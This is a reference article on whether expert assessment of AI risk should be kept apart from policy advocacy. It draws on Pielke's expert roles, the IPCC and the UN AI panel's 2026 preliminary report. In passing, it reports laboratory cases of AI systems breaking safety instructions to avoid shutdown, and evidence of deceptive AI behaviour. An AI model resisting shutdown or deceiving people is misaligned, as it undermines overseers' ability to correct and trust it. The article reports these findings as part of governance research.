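# Separating neutral assessment from advocacy in AI governance

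## What assessors and campaigners do, and the case for keeping them apart

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, technical standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some experts gather and weigh the research on AI and its dangers, then report to governments without recommending anything. Others settle on a policy and campaign publicly for governments to adopt it. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, people disagree about whether the same scientists should do both. The disagreement is partly strategic, about what persuades reluctant governments to act, and partly ethical, because a scientist who sees a danger coming may feel obliged to do more than describe it.

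### The two jobs

An assessment body is an expert group with a mandate to report the state of knowledge. The best-known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Its reports must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning they may inform a decision but not recommend one.

AI now has a counterpart, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). Its forty members come from every region and serve three-year terms independently of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", a phrase McNeil (2026) quotes in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before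 governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it plans a fuller report for 2027.

The preliminary report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security and human rights. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel described an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to act but it may be too late by the time that evidence is conclusive. An assessor can describe this dilemma, but whether to act early on thin evidence or wait is a policy decision.

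A campaigner is a person or group that works publicly for a particular policy. For example, Pause AI, an activist group that holds protests and has a British branch, campaigns for a pause, meaning a halt or deliberate slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris gives Pause AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as examples of people who advocate costly restrictions on AI development. Other campaigners ask for red lines, which are uses or capabilities of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. Role overlap occurs when one person or institution both assesses and campaigns.

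Assessors can easily move into advocacy without noticing. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, but also quotes the panel as writing that stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards "are needed". A government that dislikes international cooperation on AI would have some reason to read this as a recommendation, though it is much milder than demanding a pause.

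### Pielke's four roles for experts

Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing assessment from advocacy comes from *The Honest Broker* (2007) by Roger Pielke Jr, who has long worked on climate science and policy. The book sorts experts by their beliefs about science and democracy. On science, they may believe that knowledge has to come before action and can sometimes compel a policy (the "linear model"), or that the needs of the people who will use the knowledge should shape how researchers produce it (the "stakeholder model"). On democracy, they may see experts as joining the contest of interests like everybody else, or as using what they know to clarify the choices for whoever decides. The combinations of these beliefs give four roles.

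In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her review of Pielke's book for *American Scientist*, Jasanoff (2008) retells the example he uses to explain the four roles. A visitor from out of town wants to know where to eat. The pure scientist only tells the visitor what a healthy diet consists of. The science arbiter acts as a concierge and answers whatever questions the visitor has. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. The honest broker provides information on all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose.

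Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later summary of the framework, describes a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, an expert who hides advocacy behind a façade of science. He thinks this is the fastest way to politicise science badly. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he accuses the IPCC of it in the book. By contrast, he regards open advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy.

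In Pielke's book, the honest broker makes an effort "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", a phrase quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. People often use the term more loosely, for any impartial expert. For AI, a broker would set out policy options side by side, including a pause, compulsory testing, licensing, liability rules and doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without recommending one. Most assessment panels report only on capabilities, harms and the quality of the evidence, and leave the policy options to others. The UN panel is therefore closer to the science arbiter, although the fit is rough, because governance is one of its seven domains and it produces a general survey, whereas an arbiter answers particular questions. A field that consists only of assessors and campaigners may have nobody doing the broker's work, though Pielke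 allows that a broker is sometimes unnecessary, for instance when advocacy groups between them already cover the range of choices.

He also thinks that a single expert can hardly ever act as arbiter or broker on a contested issue, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so committees do both jobs best. He sees no shortage of advocates, and warns that authoritative advisory bodies may lose their legitimacy if they slide into advocacy. His definition of advocacy includes support for "directions of travel" as well as for specific policies, so the UN panel's remark about what is needed would count as a mild instance.

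### The strategic argument

Someone can think it entirely proper for scientists to advocate and still want separate institutions for advocacy. The case for separation is about what gets governments to act, and it has four premises.

1. Reluctant governments accept evidence only from a source that they do not see as campaigning.
2. Reluctant governments act only under pressure.
3. A body that both assesses and campaigns loses more in credibility than it gains in pressure.
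4. Separate bodies still reinforce each other.

The idea behind the first premise is familiar to people who watch the UN panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that without it one can hardly tell the panel from the interest groups already crowding into AI governance. But they are worried about influence from states and industry, which isn't campaigning in the sense used here. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that assessments need political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that institutions that lose the balance wither. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers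 line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, but it may also help explain why governments feel bound by the result. Staying out of campaigns is therefore probably one condition of acceptance among several, so the "only" in the premise is too strong, and "more readily" would be enough for the argument.

The claim that governments act only under pressure can be tested against the history of climate policy and nuclear arms control. The people closest to the AI campaigns do at least think public support is what the campaigns lack. One commenter under Shlegeris's post suggested that the biggest practical question for those who want radical action on AI is how to win massive public and government support for it.

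Assessors and campaigners could plausibly reinforce each other, since campaigners can cite the assessment and assessors can leave the demands to campaigners. But campaigners may also put governments off the whole subject. A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which is known as the radical flank effect. Separation also helps only if outsiders can verify it. The UN panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but Tucker and colleagues complain that it gives no amounts, no conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests.

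### What the trade looks like in numbers

The case for separation depends mostly on the premise about credibility and pressure, as the arithmetic below shows. The figures are hypothetical examples made up for this reference, not estimates.

Suppose a government acts only when it accepts the evidence and feels enough pressure, and that the two are independent. If separate bodies give a 0.6 chance of accepted evidence and a 0.3 chance of sufficient pressure, the chance of action is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If one body did both jobs and its lower credibility cut the chance of accepted evidence to 0.5, the chance of sufficient pressure would have to rise to 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36 to keep the chance of action at 0.18.

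A six-point rise in pressure, from 0.3 to 0.36, is enough to offset a ten-point loss of acceptance, from 0.6 to 0.5, which may look favorable to the merged body. Because the two are multiplied, what matters is the proportional change, and acceptance has fallen by a sixth while pressure has to rise by a fifth. Pressure starts low, so a fifth of it is only a few points. The premise therefore needs more careful wording than it usually gets, since a body could lose ten points of credibility, gain only seven of pressure, and still come out slightly ahead (0.5 × 0.37 = 0.185, compared with 0.18 before). Separation is clearly better when the loss of credibility is severe. If merging cut acceptance to 0.3, pressure would have to double to 0.6 to make up for it.

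The case for separation is stronger if a government that has accepted the evidence also becomes easier to press. If the chance of sufficient pressure is then 0.4, separate bodies have a 0.24 chance of achieving both acceptance and sufficient pressure. A merged body with a 0.5 chance of acceptance would need a 0.48 chance of sufficient pressure to match them.

All of this assumes that action needs both accepted evidence and sufficient pressure. If either is enough alone, the chance of action with separate bodies is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72. To match that, a merged body whose acceptance falls to 0.5 needs pressure of 0.44, a gain of fourteen points instead of six. With these numbers merging becomes harder to justify, because evidence is the likelier of the two routes and merging damages it. If the starting figures are swapped, so that evidence works with a chance of 0.3 and pressure with 0.6,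 only five points of extra pressure offset a ten-point loss of acceptance.

If credibility and pressure can substitute for each other, reinforcement matters much less, since an assessment body alone would already get to 0.6 and the campaigners would add twelve points. A body that no government believes could also still succeed through pressure alone, whereas if action needs both, it achieves nothing however much pressure it raises.

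### The duty to advocate

Some scientists would reject this whole calculation because it treats speaking out as a tactic. In *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, Nelson and Vucetich (2009) set out conservation scientists' arguments for and against advocacy as premises and conclusions. They found that the arguments against it share a form: scientists owe society their service as scientists, advocacy conflicts with some aspect of science, and so scientists should not advocate. They reply that a conflict alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because people often have conflicting obligations. An opponent must also show that the harm to science outweighs the value of the advocacy, and they think nobody has.

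Their positive argument is that good citizens have an obligation to promote, as best they can, what they are justified in thinking right. Scientists are citizens who understand evidence unusually well, so their obligation is stronger, and damage to science rarely overrides it. They also argue that silence amounts to support for whatever policy the most powerful people favour, so it isn't neutral. But they require advocates to lay out their reasoning in full and to use only arguments they believe are sound, not ones that are merely persuasive.

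The argument is a good one about individuals, but its implications for institutions are less clear. A scientist can fulfil a citizen's duty outside the panel's work, after a three-year term, or by resigning, and a mandate that binds a panel's reports need not silence its members for life. The duty conflicts with separation during the term, when a member thinks the matter is urgent.

The two sides partly mean different things by credibility. Nelson and Vucetich point to E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco as effective advocates whose scientific standing did not suffer. But they define scientific credibility as something only other scientists can confer, whereas the strategic argument is about credibility with ministers and diplomats. They concede that hostile outsiders can make an advocate less effective, but answer that one should not avoid doing a good thing because it might fail.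 That may be right as ethics, but someone trying to get a treaty has to care whether it fails. They also cite surveys in which most of the attentive public wanted scientists to work closely with managers to integrate results into decisions, though this is much milder than campaigning against managers.

Their definition of advocacy includes assessing policy positions, even without recommending any, so Pielke's honest broker would be an advocate under it.

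### Can a report be neutral at all?

Separation seems to presuppose that somebody can report facts without taking sides. Jasanoff, who studies how science and politics shape each other, doubts that the line between reporting and taking sides is stable enough for this. Pielke contrasts people deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, who need information, with the same people deciding whether to permit abortion, who will still disagree however much information they get. Jasanoff replies that questions shift between the two kinds as knowledge grows. Burning carbon was once a lifestyle question, but climate change has made it more like the tornado decision. She also denies that experts always serve the public best by offering more options. In 1984, Britain's Warnock Commission proposed allowing experiments on embryos only up to fourteen days old, and narrowing the options in this way made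 a bitter dispute manageable.

This rests on a more general claim, that collecting and organising information already involves values, which ought to be open to democratic scrutiny. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, gives the most exact account of where those values enter. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists always have to decide whether they have enough. That decision carries inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is a value judgement. In *Values in Science*, Douglas gives the example of toxicologists who examined liver slides from rats that had received dioxin, a contaminant, for two years. They disagreed about which slides showed cancerous changes, and three rounds of evaluation over twelve years produced differing results. Anyone classifying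 a borderline slide has to risk one mistake or the other, and can legitimately consider how bad each would be.

The evidence dilemma is the same kind of problem on a larger scale. In the UN panel's press release, its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. A panel has to decide how much of that evidence to require before it reports a finding. Requiring more protects against false alarms but makes late warnings more likely, so any threshold involves a value judgment.

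Douglas limits the role of values in science. They may play an indirect role in weighing evidence, by helping to set how much is enough, but not a direct role, as a reason for believing the claim, because that is wishful thinking. A direct role is acceptable in deciding what to do with the results. This comes close to redrawing the line between assessor and campaigner without pretending that assessors have no values, since an assessor's values would affect how much evidence is required and a campaigner's would affect the choice of policy. Kevin Elliott, another philosopher, objects that scientists' reasoning is often opaque, even to themselves, so outsiders cannot tell which role a value has played. Douglas suggests watching whether a scientist's claims shift as new evidence arrives. If they never do, the scientist is either treating preferences as evidence or weighing one kind of error far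 more heavily than another, and either is a reason to discount the scientist's view.

Critics of the UN's AI panel have made the same complaint. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) examines the panel's definition of AI, which adapts earlier wording from the OECD and the EU's AI Act. He finds that each revision makes the people who design and train the systems less visible, so an apparent attempt at neutrality obscures who is accountable. McNeil argues more broadly that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity reflects political assumptions about what AI is for.

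These criticisms undermine any assessor's claim to be value-free. They do much less damage to the strategic argument, which needs governments to see assessors as distinct from campaigners, because people can keep that distinction while admitting that both have values. The criticisms do change how an assessor ought to behave. Jasanoff would have experts act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives and be open about the limits of their information. The UN panel does not yet fully meet that standard. Tucker and colleagues object that its forty members presented a smooth consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point".

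A more radical answer is to give up on the neutral expert. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's proposal that analysts accept that all analysis serves some constituency, and use their partisanship to help solve shared problems rather than to close off choice. The proposal is attractive for domestic politics, but a suspicious foreign ministry seems unlikely to accept a report from a self-declared partisan, even a thoughtful one.

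### Too few trusted names

Keeping the roles apart also raises a practical problem, because AI safety is a small field and ministers and newspaper readers would recognise only a handful of its scientists. If those scientists must choose between sitting on panels and speaking out on policy, either the panels or the campaigns will lose their most persuasive voices.

The objection makes a real difference to the arithmetic above. If campaigns without famous scientists reach sufficient pressure with a chance of 0.25 instead of 0.3, separate bodies have only a 0.15 chance of success. A merged body with the original 0.3 chance of sufficient pressure matches that if its chance of acceptance is 0.5. But a panel doesn't need only famous members. The UN panel drew its forty members from many disciplines and regions, and a campaign for a pause would not miss most of them. The shortage is real for the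 few people, such as Bengio, whom both sides want, and their choice of role matters a great deal.

### Whether campaigning harms judgement

The concern so far has been whether governments will believe assessors who also campaign. Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, raises the possibility that campaigning also makes people worse at working out what is true. If so, a scientist who did both jobs would make worse assessments even if nobody knew about the campaigning.

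He contrasts "radicals", who push for costly restrictions, with "moderates" like himself, who try to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. He argues that company staff know the subject and notice bluffing, so he has to be accurate, can add caveats without losing his listeners, and often learns something. Radicals address policymakers and the public, who know less and give the matter less attention, which puts radicals under pressure to be striking and confident. He thinks this makes many of them sloppy. He concedes that moderates grow too friendly towards the companies, and that none of this proves the moderates' strategy right. He later said that he had written the post in about twenty minutes and should have taken longer.

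This is one practitioner's impression, and his moderates are not assessors in the sense used here. They want something from the companies, which makes them issue advocates with an expert audience. But the mechanism, that people reason better when informed listeners can catch their mistakes, also applies to assessors.

In the replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the most prominent voice for stopping AI development, argued that people who get called moderate have been selected for beliefs that sound agreeable. He cited a forecast from people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, that put the median arrival of human-level AI around 2050, and a report by Joseph Carlsmith that estimated the risk at 5%. Others corrected his account of the Carlsmith report, and he accepted the correction. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, while the post defended moderate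 strategies. Shlegeris said the forecasts dated from a time when hardly anyone was yet pressing companies for concrete safety changes. He had also complained that people moving into activism paid little attention to how it might affect their thinking. The main organiser of Pause AI in Britain reported, in a one-line reply, having thought about it a lot. A different commenter agreed with Shlegeris and thought the case for taking AI risk seriously was strong enough that advocates could win while telling the whole truth.

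Two of the replies also apply to assessors. One commenter observed that nearly all the advantages on the list would apply even more to a physicist, and compared the argument to looking for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Small changes at companies are easier to reason about than the governance of a whole technology, so the clearer thinking may come from the easier question. An assessment panel that confines itself to well-documented harms runs the same risk. Another commenter pointed out that moderates test their ideas against reality as company staff interpret it, and so take on the staff's assumptions along with their corrections. The UN panel has a similar problem. It warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence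 from those developers.

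## How assessment bodies protect their neutrality

Outsiders cannot inspect scientists' motives, so assessment bodies try to earn trust through procedure. Governments set a mandate, somebody chooses the authors, the authors write a draft, reviewers comment on it, somebody approves the final text, and the authors present it to the public. Bias can enter at any of these steps. The IPCC, the UN panel, and the experts who write the International AI Safety Report guard against it in different ways. Governments commissioned that report, a review of research on general-purpose AI, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England.

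*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describe how the IPCC works. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take on a similar role. The table compares the IPCC's arrangements with those of the two AI bodies.

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN panel |
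|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| What governments do | Nominate experts, comment on drafts, approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Who has the last word on the text | Governments on the summary, scientists on the full report | The experts | The forty members |
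| Time for one report | Five to seven years | About a year | A year (about three months for the preliminary report) |

### The mandate

The UN panel works under *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025. The panel's members synthesise existing research and issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report and governments discuss what to do.

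*The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* also makes no policy recommendations, "as requested", Bengio explains in it. So governments wanted this restraint at least as much as the scientists did. The restriction is newer than the IPCC, whose founding charge in 1988 included "a comprehensive review and recommendations".

A mandate can also avoid disputes by excluding some subjects. The UN panel is not allowed to discuss military AI, so its report omits lethal autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This exclusion presumably made the resolution easier to adopt, but it leaves the report with little about the uses of AI that worry defence ministries most.

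Governments also kept some control over the panel's future, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in a 2027 review. Members can write what they like, but they know that the governments reading their report will soon decide whether the panel continues in its present form.

### Choosing the authors

Governments and organisations nominate experts to write IPCC reports, but a bureau of scientists makes the final choice, based on expertise and a balance of region, gender, institution and discipline.

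Candidates for the UN panel applied through an open call. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 of them, the Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General then proposed forty people for the General Assembly to appoint as a single list. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. As UN experts on mission, members promise not to take instructions from any government.

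Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so throughout their term. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. This is probably why the panel can follow its rules while Tucker and colleagues still complain that outsiders cannot see individual members' interests. Publication would matter because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

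Governments have less influence over who writes the AI Safety Report. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person to an advisory panel, while the more than a hundred experts who contributed had "full discretion" over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The 2024 interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had instead placed "ultimate responsibility" on the chair, Bengio. Giving the final decision to a group makes it harder to claim that the report expresses his own opinions.

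### Drafting and review

IPCC authors settle disagreements by discussion and never vote. Where they cannot agree, they use fixed terms for uncertainty that each stand for a range of probabilities ("likely" means at least a 66% chance). They can also present rival interpretations side by side. External reviewers then comment on the drafts over several rounds. In 2010 the IPCC's chair and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the whole procedure.

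AI moves so fast that researchers often publish important results without peer review. Companies also keep much of the best data to themselves. The AI Safety Report therefore accepts unreviewed work that its writers judge to be original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. This keeps the report current, but makes it rely more on their judgement and less on that of journal referees.

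The UN panel had even less time. Its members first met in March 2026 and held one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. The panel presented it as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of the external scrutiny comes after publication. That is defensible for a preliminary report, but governments received the text before the wider field had tested it.

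UN staff also helped with the writing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had wanted the UN to provide only logistics and did not want its digital office to run the secretariat. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, the panel's report states (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Three people from the United Nations University supported the drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN. These three answered to the panel on substance and to their university on administration. This is a sensible arrangement, though the only evidence outsiders have that it worked is the panel's own account.

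The resolution sets few working methods for the panel. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. The panel's account of its process in July gives the number of meetings but no rule for settling disagreements.

Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the 2024 edition of the AI Safety Report objected in print that its tone was "excessively negative", so readers can tell roughly which way the argument ran. The UN panel reports conflicting studies, such as American data showing a relative employment decline of about 15% among young workers in exposed occupations and Danish data showing almost no effect, but it does not say which members disagreed with which findings, or why.

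### Who has the last word

Scientists write the IPCC's long technical reports and keep control of them. They also draft a short summary of each report for policymakers, which representatives of 195 governments must approve line by line. If a delegation objects to a sentence, the delegates have to find wording everybody can accept. Pouget and colleagues think this political buy-in helps carry the findings directly into national and international policy.

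A 2024 proposal was for the UN to follow the IPCC's example and leave a faster, scientist-led report on advanced AI to a separate body. The concern was that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the material on AI risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a similar arrangement, with an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts.

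Tony Oweke, the developing countries' negotiator, recalls that his bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, no government approves the panel's report. Governments hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and receive the report at the Global Dialogue.

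The UN panel and the AI Safety Report, both led by Bengio, let scientists decide the final text. No AI body makes governments agree on a description of the problem sentence by sentence, as the IPCC's plenary does. This keeps the panel's findings freer of political bargaining, but governments can ignore them because they never approved them.

### The launch on 1 July 2026

According to the web page summary of its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members wrote that they knew of no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and pointed to laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also listed subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on productivity and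 jobs, its environmental footprint, and how far it helps non-state groups make biological weapons.

At the press conference, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" and then left, citing respect for the panel's independence, before Bengio and Ressa took questions. This account comes from the United Nations transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software.

Most of the reporters wanted advice, and one from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. Bengio replied that this was not the panel's role, and that making policy recommendations would make its work "very politicized", which would "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence. Ressa conceded that declining might sound like a cop-out, but said that the approach made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".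 Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded, also describes the lack of recommendations as a choice that protects the panel, though the members had little choice under the resolution.

Amélie Bautelier of the news agency AFP objected that thirty years ago the IPCC also mostly described the science, "and it didn't work", and that many of its experts have since begun telling governments what to do. She asked whether the panel would face the same limit.

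Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate that the panel lacks, and that scientists can speak out on policy elsewhere, as he and Ressa do. He argued that truth and preferences are different things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. His example was the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary. He said people who had watched that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

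The last part of this reply answers a different complaint from Bautelier's. She said that accurate description had failed to produce action, but the fights over the IPCC's summary are about whether governments let the description stay accurate. Only the Global Dialogue addresses her point, and its powers are modest. It meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. At the second meeting, in 2027, they will also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings". If the Dialogue produces little, her objection stands, and campaigners will have to press governments to act.

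The co-chairs also found it hard to stop at description. Ressa said that governments need courage, and called for regulating "the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself" instead of individual posts. She presented this as the report's strongest directional claim. Bengio explained that countries in the Global South cannot meet the challenge individually, then told a reporter he would let her "jump to your own conclusions." Some of this is advocacy under Pielke's definition, which includes support for a general policy direction. Ressa did say, before an appeal to citizens, that she was not speaking as a panel chair.

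The written report is more carefully worded, though not throughout. It mostly ties a measure to a goal, for instance by saying that national AI safety institutes or training placements for regulators "may help" to build capacity, and leaves governments to decide whether they want that goal. Elsewhere it says that proactive investment "is needed". The first form is easier to defend as neutral, because a government that rejects the goal can still accept the statement.

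### Why agreement makes findings cautious

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when forty people from different countries have to agree, the text moves towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described what survived as the minimum everyone agreed on. In the report's disclaimer, the panel makes the slightly weaker claim of broad consensus.

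Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had more often understated than exaggerated the effects of warming, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it largely to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism, which would operate even without government delegates present. The need for government approval may add to it. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making over-optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

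Suppose, for example, that the members of a panel put the chance of some disaster at between 2% and 20%, with a median of 8%. The strongest statement that all of them would sign is "at least 2%". Suppose also that a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent the disaster, which would cost 20 units. The precaution is worth buying if the chance exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A minister who reads "at least 2%" as "about 2%" would decline it, although the median member's estimate would justify it. A panel that published the whole range would let the minister see this without recommending anything.

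The caution of consensus findings does little harm when the agreed minimum is enough to justify action, and it may help, since a finding that forty sceptical readers accepted is harder to dismiss. It does the most harm with unlikely disasters, where the case for acting depends on possibilities that a consensus leaves out. This is a particular problem in AI safety, where many of the most serious worries are about such disasters.

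Assessors can protect their neutrality by describing several possible futures. At the press conference, Bengio described one in which AI progress stalls and another in which AI systems speed up AI research, and said that nobody knows which will happen. He said that societies are unprepared for the second and that governments need to make decisions that would work in any of these futures. People who disagree about how likely a future is can still agree that it is plausible, so the panel could report serious possibilities without first agreeing on how likely each one was.

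### The cost of waiting

Neutral assessment is slow, and the evidence dilemma makes delay harmful. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, they would become more than a thousand times longer, and governments would receive a report on systems no longer in use.

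As an example, Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and the systems improve in the meantime. He thought that economic institutions such as the World Bank and the IMF had earned their reputation by waiting for strong evidence, but that this habit might not suit the speed of AI. Ressa said that mistakes with AI may be irreversible. If she is right, warning too late can do more damage than raising a false alarm.

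Between annual reports, the panel plans to publish thematic briefs on fast-moving subjects, possibly including child safety and the environment. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. They would let the panel speak sooner but raise the risk of an error that hostile governments could use against it.

Technical evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American non-profit, can work much faster than the panels. They test AI systems themselves, whereas the panels review what others have found. The panel's figure on task length comes from METR's work. Evaluators can protect their neutrality by asking narrow questions, such as whether a system can complete a given task, and by publishing their methods so that others can check the answer. However, the UN panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose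 to share. This limited access means that evaluators can depend on the companies they assess even if they stay out of policy campaigns.

### Whether neutrality wins acceptance

The strategic argument for separation is that reluctant governments will more readily accept evidence from people who do not campaign. The closest thing to a test of this at the UN was the General Assembly's vote on the panel's members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote.

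The American representative, who had asked for the vote, called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer quotes the US delegation as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The delegation also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way". More open selection might have answered that complaint, but the panel could have done nothing about the others, because they concern who should have authority over AI and the panel had not yet published anything.

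Ukraine's objection was narrower. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The concern was the nominee's independence, and a promise to serve in a personal capacity did not resolve it.

Otherwise the support was broad. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined, and so did Ukraine, despite abstaining from the vote. The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote. After the report came out, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised how much scientific consensus experts from different countries had reached so quickly. One university's commentary is weak evidence of the Chinese government's view, but it fits Ressa's claim that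 the report is usable in Beijing.

The United States did not back the 2026 AI Safety Report either, although that report makes no recommendations and has no connection to UN authority. The most likely explanation is that American policy had changed, and a neutral tone will not win over a government that no longer wants to discuss AI safety. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" in 2023, with Vice President J.D. Vance, who told the 2025 Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

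None of this isolates the effect of neutrality. Countries voted on a list of names, so their votes are better evidence of whether they wanted a panel than of whether they believe its findings. There was also no rival panel that regularly made recommendations, so the result can't be compared with one.

The nearest comparison, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, counts somewhat against the strong form of the argument. The United Nations describes this body, which preceded the panel, as a temporary, policy-oriented group that advised the Secretary-General. Its 2024 report proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and governments created both within a year. So experts who openly made recommendations did get governments to act. But they asked only for a review body and a meeting, which required little of governments. A proposal to halt development of the most capable AI systems would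 test their credibility much more.

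## What advocacy costs scientists in credibility

The case for separate institutions depends on the premise that a body that both assesses and campaigns loses more by being less credible than it gains by applying pressure. Social scientists have tested whether advocacy reduces credibility, usually by showing people a fictional scientist, varying whether the scientist takes a side, and asking how much they trust the scientist. Some of these experiments found no loss of trust, while others found a severe loss among people who disliked the side the scientist took.

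Many of the results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Climate scientists who call for action

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from plain information to support for a specific policy. A member of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. Five of the six versions did not harm Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. He lost credibility only when he supported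 nuclear power, as Alabrese, Capozza and Garg note in *Politicized Scientists* (2024).

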